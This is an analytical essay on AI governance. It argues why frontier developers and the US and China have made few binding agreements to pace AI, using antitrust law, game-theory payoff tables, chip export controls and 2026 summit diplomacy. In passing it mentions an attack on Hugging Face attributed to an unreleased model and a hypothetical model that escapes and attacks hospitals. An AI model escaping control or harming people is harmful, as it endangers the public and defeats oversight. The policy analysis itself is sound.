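The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that an agreement to pace AI development could look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint projects partial protection, but the firm thinks companies may need the government's involvement or a new exemption from Congress.

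A safety motive would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Justice Department has also challenged an alleged agreement to slow down. In 1969, it accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. In that case, the public would have gained from faster progress.

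According to Infobae, Amodei's second step needs an antitrust exemption so that competitors can negotiate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". Companies can indeed do a good deal without an exemption. Each can delay its own models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for a law that would bind them all. But without one, they cannot safely agree to limit the rate of progress.

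This gives the companies another reason to ask for legislation. A developer that wants a binding limit on its rivals may not be able to set one lawfully by contract, even if every rival is willing. Antitrust law can therefore explain why the companies had no formal pact by the end of 2026, though not why Zuckerberg did not want one.

### Follow-through by December 2026

Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the developers are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A company that grants full access alone may give away useful secrets while its rivals keep theirs. Weaker access makes it harder to check any later promise to slow down.

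OpenAI's November proposal would require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. It also promised to publish its own perplexity figures over time. In the race model, publishing capabilities can increase the danger if companies use the figures only to judge how close their rivals are. But companies need a common measure before they can agree on a limit.

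Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. The proposal does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. A company could sign such an agreement and still choose 0.4.

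Amodei's proposals rely on law, and one of them can be compared directly with what Anthropic is doing voluntarily. Exame reports that Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the capabilities of its successors. For a law that binds every frontier developer, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait a short time alone and says it would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too. The race example predicts this kind of gap, with an effort of 0.4 alone and 4 under a common rule.

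This is better evidence for the collective action explanation than a general complaint about competition would be, because Anthropic has named both numbers. But Anthropic doesn't have to act on the larger number until a legislature adopts it, and a long wait for every company could also protect the leading company's position. A bill with a 60-day wait would be a good test, particularly if it included terms Anthropic disliked.

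## Agreements between governments, above all the United States and China

No court can fine the United States or China for breaking an AI agreement. According to the collective action account, this is the main reason they have not made a strong one. Each government would limit its own developers if the other did the same, but fears falling behind if the other only pretends to comply. An agreement therefore needs a way for each side to verify the other's compliance, and a penalty that makes cheating unattractive.

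Free riding may be harder to overcome between countries than within one. A single state such as Illinois can bind every developer that wants customers there, but a Chinese developer with few American customers has little reason to obey an American law. If China broke an agreement, the United States would have to punish it directly, for example by raising tariffs, withholding chips or leaving the agreement too. These measures can also hurt the country that imposes them, and they come too late if cheating has already produced a decisive lead.

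Verification is also difficult. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even sharing safety methods can be awkward because some safety work also makes models more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues point out. Just Security mentions regulating chips as a partial solution, since inspectors can examine physical objects. They could count the chips in a data centre without seeing model weights, though they would learn less about what the chips were doing.

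Chatham House also argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty, because it can regulate at home whenever it likes. This is less convincing, because a domestic law cannot restrain a developer in Beijing. A US government worried about Chinese models could therefore still gain something from a treaty.

### Two deals, both better than none

On the distributional account, governments may prefer several possible agreements to no agreement and still disagree about which one to sign. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made this argument in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), a study of international communications, including radio frequencies and satellites. He found that the main difficulty was usually choosing among workable arrangements rather than preventing cheating, and that more powerful states tended to get the arrangement they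 preferred.

Suppose the United States and China are considering two agreements with identical safety tests. American controls on chip exports stay in place under agreement A and end under agreement B. These invented figures show each country's yearly gain compared with having no agreement.

| | China signs A | China signs B |
|---|---|---|
| US signs A | US 6, China 2 | Neither gains |
| US signs B | Neither gains | US 2, China 6 |

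Both countries prefer either agreement to none, and once both have signed A, neither gains by switching to B alone. They disagree over which one to sign. Krasner argued that a powerful state can get the agreement it prefers by deciding who takes part, by moving first so that others have to follow, or by linking the issue to another one. For example, the United States could threaten to tighten chip controls much further if they reached no agreement, so that China would lose more by holding out for B.

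The political scientist James Fearon combined the two accounts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Governments must first agree on terms and then make each other keep to them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, the terms are easier to enforce, as they are between companies that do business repeatedly. But agreement is harder to reach, because better terms would also last for many years and are therefore worth holding out for.

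In the example, suppose that a country that cheats gains an extra 3 for one year, after which the agreement collapses for good. Under A, China can have 2 every year or 5 once. It will comply only if it values each year's payoff at least 60% as much as the previous year's. The last column of the next table shows how long China would go without any agreement to get B instead of A, if both sides would keep to whichever agreement they signed.

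| Value of each year's payoff, relative to the year before | Would China keep to A? | Longest wait for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 1 year |
| 90% | Yes | 10 years |

A compromise that gave each country 4 a year would hold even at 50%, because complying would be worth 8 in total and cheating only 7. Unequal terms are therefore harder to enforce as well as to accept.

Some American officials talk as if there were no long future with AI to bargain over. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). If a government believed this literally, nobody could trust it to keep an agreement, just as nobody could trust a company that expects the next model to settle the race. But it would also have little reason to hold out for better terms. On Fearon's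 logic, such governments can still make agreements that need no enforcement, and most agreements between the United States and China so far need none.

### The summit declarations

Since 2023, governments have issued a declaration at each of a series of international AI summits. None of these declarations is binding.

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
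| Seoul, ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

In the Bletchley declaration, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration did not require them to do anything about it, so they gave up little by signing. Their signatures are therefore very weak evidence about whether the United States or China would accept a limit that required a significant sacrifice.

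The refusals are more informative. About 60 countries signed the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Free riding is a poor explanation, because China had signed and the text cost almost nothing to honour. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text was not practical enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. So one government disliked regulation, while the other said that it wanted a more serious document. (Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. Chatham House says it has focused on attracting American investment and aligning its business environment with America's.)

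The Trump administration has kept objecting to international rules for reasons unrelated to whether other countries would comply. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September 2026 that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Even perfect Chinese compliance would not answer that objection, because it concerns who makes the rules. That is a distributional question, although Kratsios may simply oppose international regulation on principle.

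### Chips as a weapon, a product and a bargaining chip

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. A government can impose such controls without a promise from any other government, so they suit a country that wants to stay ahead and doubts that an agreement would hold. A larger lead might also give American developers time to be careful. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately can make the race worse, and the controls give China a reason to distrust American proposals on safety. Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese commentators who thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead and expected more controls to follow.

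The controls have also divided Americans. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, worth about $22 billion at an assumed $25,000 each. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Still, potential sales on this scale give Nvidia good reason to lobby, and its position closely matches its interests, as distributional conflict predicts.

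Washington became stricter in November. On the 16th, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. These steps followed a scandal over Huang's relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, not any Chinese defection from an AI agreement. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. The scandal strengthened the members of Congress who already wanted tighter controls.

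One of their bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. In the example above, the ban would rule out agreement B. China might then settle for A, since it would have nothing to wait for. Or it might put its effort into making its own chips and decide that an agreement that doesn't include American chips is not worth having.

### The 2026 dialogue

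American and Chinese officials talked about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi's meeting in Beijing in May 2026 produced new channels for consultation, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called their promise uncertain. According to Asia Times, Reuters reported plans for an official AI dialogue on 21 July. The attack on Hugging Face that month may have added some urgency to the talks, but the Beijing meeting had already prepared the way for them.

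China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the preparatory talks took place alongside trade negotiations. That makes it easier to link AI and trade in the way Krasner described.

| Date in 2026 | Result | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | A regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents | A definition of an incident |
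| 10 November | Bessent expects the two sides to share methods for testing models before release | Any duty to run the tests |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI | A written text and a way to monitor it |
| 20 November | Trump announces "joint guardrails" | Details of any kind |

Bessent described the planned exchange of testing methods in a speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. A channel for reporting incidents can do this without penalties. If an American model escapes and attacks Chinese hospitals, both governments will want China to know quickly that it was an accident. This is closer to a coordination problem than a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side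 gives up much by solving it. However, a government might hide an embarrassing incident, and without a definition of what must be reported, it could say that the incident did not count.

The military understanding is a harder test. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The account came from Bessent. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The quoted words are broader than Bessent's version and do not mention military operations. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

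Monitoring matters here because the incentive to cheat is strong. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If each side fears that the other's computers will act first, each has a reason to remove slower human decision-makers from its own system, even if both would be safer with humans in charge. An unwritten promise does not change the incentives in this prisoner's dilemma.

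The "joint guardrails" could turn out to be more substantial, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says there was no information on what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Conventional military diplomacy was also slow. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December, when a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was days away, that the two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. It attributed the slow progress partly to differing views within the American administration, so at least some of the delay had domestic causes.

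Up to that point, the two governments had agreed on measures that placed almost no burden on their developers. Both explanations predict this. A government that fears free riding will avoid burdensome promises until it can check the other's behaviour, and one that is fighting over terms will settle the uncontroversial parts first. Published drafts would make it easier to tell which explanation is right. Disagreement over inspectors would suggest a collective action problem, while disagreement over chips would suggest a distributional one.

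A stronger agreement might have to deal with both free riding and distributional conflict. Just Security compares AI with nuclear energy, where countries get help with peaceful uses through the International Atomic Energy Agency in exchange for promising not to build weapons. The help settles part of the distributional conflict, and inspections make it harder to free ride. But nuclear material is much better defined and harder to hide than software. Governments also negotiated that bargain while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt. Chatham House argues that binding coordination on AI may likewise have to wait for a crisis, as the Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety norms, which would mean that the attack on Hugging Face was not a large enough crisis.

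### Would American rules let China win?

Many American opponents of AI rules say that China would not follow them. In September 2026, Trump said he worried about giving up America's lead and argued that winning would help with the risks (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In June, Bessent had said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump has also given similar warnings to people who want to restrict data centres, whose main complaints are about electricity, water and noise rather than AI safety.

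Anyone who opposes rules only because of China should become more willing to accept them when China offers restraint. Xi made such an offer, at least in words. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by China's account of the September summit, he told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Yet *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) describes Trump as resisting curbs at that summit. Trump may reasonably have doubted that Xi would act on his words, but he did not name any Chinese action that would change his mind.

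Trump's tone changed in November. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on the 8th, he said, "I don't mind guardrails", and that he would work with Democrats on them as long as the rules did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). The timing fits the Democrats' winning both houses of Congress five days earlier better than it fits Xi's offer, made more than six weeks before the interview. Trump announced joint guardrails after he met Xi again, so Chinese diplomacy may have had some influence too. A clearer test would be whether he signs a strict American law after China has accepted an equivalent rule, but nothing like that has happened.

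Trump gave another reason to oppose rules in September, when he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. If he believes that, the argument about China is an extra reason for him but not the decisive one.

Chip policy is another test of the argument, because anyone who fears a Chinese lead above all else should want to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. Bessent passes this test better than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who favoured selling American chips to China. Trump allowed the H200 sales in 2025 but said in November that he wanted China to get only "older chips", and would accept it getting none. He also said that China would make its own if America refused to sell. This argument is reasonable, since dependence on American chips might slow China's own industry. Even so, an administration that sells chips to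 its rival evidently thinks commercial interests are worth some risk to its lead, and it could think the same about safety.

The size of the American lead also matters. Bessent said in November that China's efforts to build its own chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, requiring American companies to publish safety frameworks or wait a few weeks before release would hardly let China catch up, but a long pause might. The argument therefore has some force against a halt to training but very little against a law like California's. However, Chinese models could be much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are.

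### China's own rules

Trump said in the same interview that China has no guardrails. Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, reports that the interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump answered that whatever Xi says is law there. His answer sounds more like an explanation of how China could regulate AI than evidence that it does not.

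China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Providers of services that are open to the public and can influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for models to refuse at least 95% of the questions they should not answer. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, after getting approval. By comparison, California's frontier AI law requires no approval before release.

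These rules mainly govern what models say, including about politics, and do not cover models that the public in mainland China cannot use. They would probably not have covered a Chinese version of the unreleased model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. China's official guidance on dangers such as loss of control is voluntary. So Trump's claim is wrong as he stated it, though it seems right that China has no binding equivalent of American state laws on catastrophic risk.

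China's record also suggests that it does not always put its technology companies first. Just Security notes that a campaign against them between 2020 and 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off their value. The Communist Party accepted those losses for the sake of control. If it thought AI threatened its control, it might accept some losses for safety, whatever the United States did. But that would not make it willing to let American inspectors in.

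### Do voters care what China does?

If American voters wanted AI rules only when China had them too, politicians would have a good reason to wait. A survey experiment could test whether voters think this way by telling randomly chosen groups different things about Chinese conduct and asking them all about the same American rule. Sound experiments of this kind on AI are hard to find, so no reliable estimate of the effect is available. The results of the climate experiments, in which only unconditional foreign pledges raised support, may not apply to a technology with military uses.

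The closest well-known study is *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. They gave randomly chosen groups different descriptions of AI competition with China, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI or work harder to cooperate. The descriptions did not differ on whether China had adopted or refused safety rules, so the study cannot show whether support for American rules depends on what China does. The survey also took place four years before ChatGPT was released.

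A better experiment would need at least three groups: one told that China has adopted the same rule, one told that China has refused, and one told nothing about China. If about half of people support the rule, the experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, or 4,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups. Even a real effect of that size might not matter much politically, because if support fell from 70% to 65% when China refused, a large majority would still want the rule.
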